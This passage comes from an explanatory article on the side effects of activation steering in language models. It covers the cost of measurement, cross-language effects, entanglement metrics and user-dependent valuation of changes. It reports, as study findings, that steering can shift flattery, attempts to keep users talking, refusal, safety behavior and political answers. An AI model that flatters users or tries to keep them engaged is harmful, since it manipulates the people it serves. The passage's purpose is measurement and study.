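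The most plausible explanation is that steering makes replies longer by adding real content, such as examples and suggestions, and the judge's scores reflect that content. The scores for these behaviors don't usually all rise and fall together. On unsteered replies, the strongest pattern in them explained at most 10% of the variance. Still, a user might describe the whole change as "the answers got longer" and would be unlikely to count 30 separate side effects.

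### What the full matrix costs and leaves out

The full matrix requires 128,640 replies per model (67 behaviors × 96 prompts × 20 replies). Scoring each reply on all 67 behaviors requires more than eight million judgments. Based on the running times that Ong and colleagues report, generating and judging the replies takes roughly 180 to 210 hours on one data-center graphics processor.

Someone who plans to use a single steering direction needs only one row, which takes 1,920 replies and about three hours, plus the work of finding a safe range of strengths. The forecast needs about as many unsteered replies, but the same replies can be used for every direction, so it saves work for someone screening many. For one direction, it makes more sense to steer the model and measure the result.

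The percentage of linked pairs depends on which behaviors are on the list. Some are closely related, such as guiding a student with questions and guiding a student toward discovery, and adding more like them would produce more links. Ong and colleagues checked pairs of behaviors that can hardly occur together and found that these were no more common among the linked pairs than among all pairs.

The list of 67 behaviors still leaves out many others, including math accuracy and age bias, which changed in Claude 3 Sonnet. Side effects can also depend on the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma models. When they switched from English prompts to four other languages, one simple steering method kept its intended effect (0.31 points on a two-point scale in both cases), but the drop in how relevant the replies were to the request grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points.

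In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three chat models and tested their reasoning and conduct using 18 datasets. Whichever behavior they steered, reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. The largest changes were in social behaviors, such as flattery and trying to keep the user talking, and in moral and political judgments. These changed by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% in the other two models. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steering also changed safety behavior far more than knowledge scores.

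Siu and colleagues got these results even after discarding every setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Removing this filter often more than doubled the side effects of steering refusal or hallucination. But steering that changed next-token predictions only slightly on average could still change the model's behavior noticeably.

### When a side effect is a cost

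An unintended change may be harmless or even welcome. In Claude 3 Sonnet, amplifying a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered all nine bias scores without reducing accuracy on the same questions. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't meant to affect. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, so they weren't just a general effect of small disturbances.

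Researchers differ on how to count such changes. Siu and colleagues square them, which removes the sign:

entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (yⱼ(steered) − yⱼ)²)

Here yⱼ is the score on test j, and the sum covers the n tests of behaviors that steering wasn't meant to change. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, entanglement is 10 points, the same as if both had fallen, because squaring counts improvements as damage. Yang and colleagues let improvements offset declines, so the two changes cancel out in their average. Their method can therefore hide damage to one behavior when an unrelated one improves.

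Keeping the sign of a change also requires deciding which direction is better. When Siu and colleagues steered models to hallucinate less, the models' political answers moved as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. People would disagree about which shift is an improvement, though many would object to any political shift from a setting meant to improve accuracy.

Whether a change is good can depend entirely on the use. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its score for building up explanations step by step by 0.92 points and lowered the punchiness of its advertising copy by 0.89. A tutoring company would welcome this, and an advertising agency would not. One could write the overall value of steering behavior i as

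Vᵢ = Σ uⱼΔᵢⱼ

where uⱼ is how much a particular user values an increase in behavior j. The tutoring company and the agency would use the same Δ with different weights. A general chatbot serves both kinds of customer at once, so no single set of weights would suit everyone who uses it.

The objection therefore affects how people should weigh side effects, but they still have to measure them first. A company with one specific use should measure them on its own prompts, because Δ is an average over six very different kinds of prompt. In Gemma-3-4B, the differences between those kinds were hard to reproduce. After Ong and colleagues subtracted each pair's overall average, the results from two halves of the prompts correlated at only 0.28.
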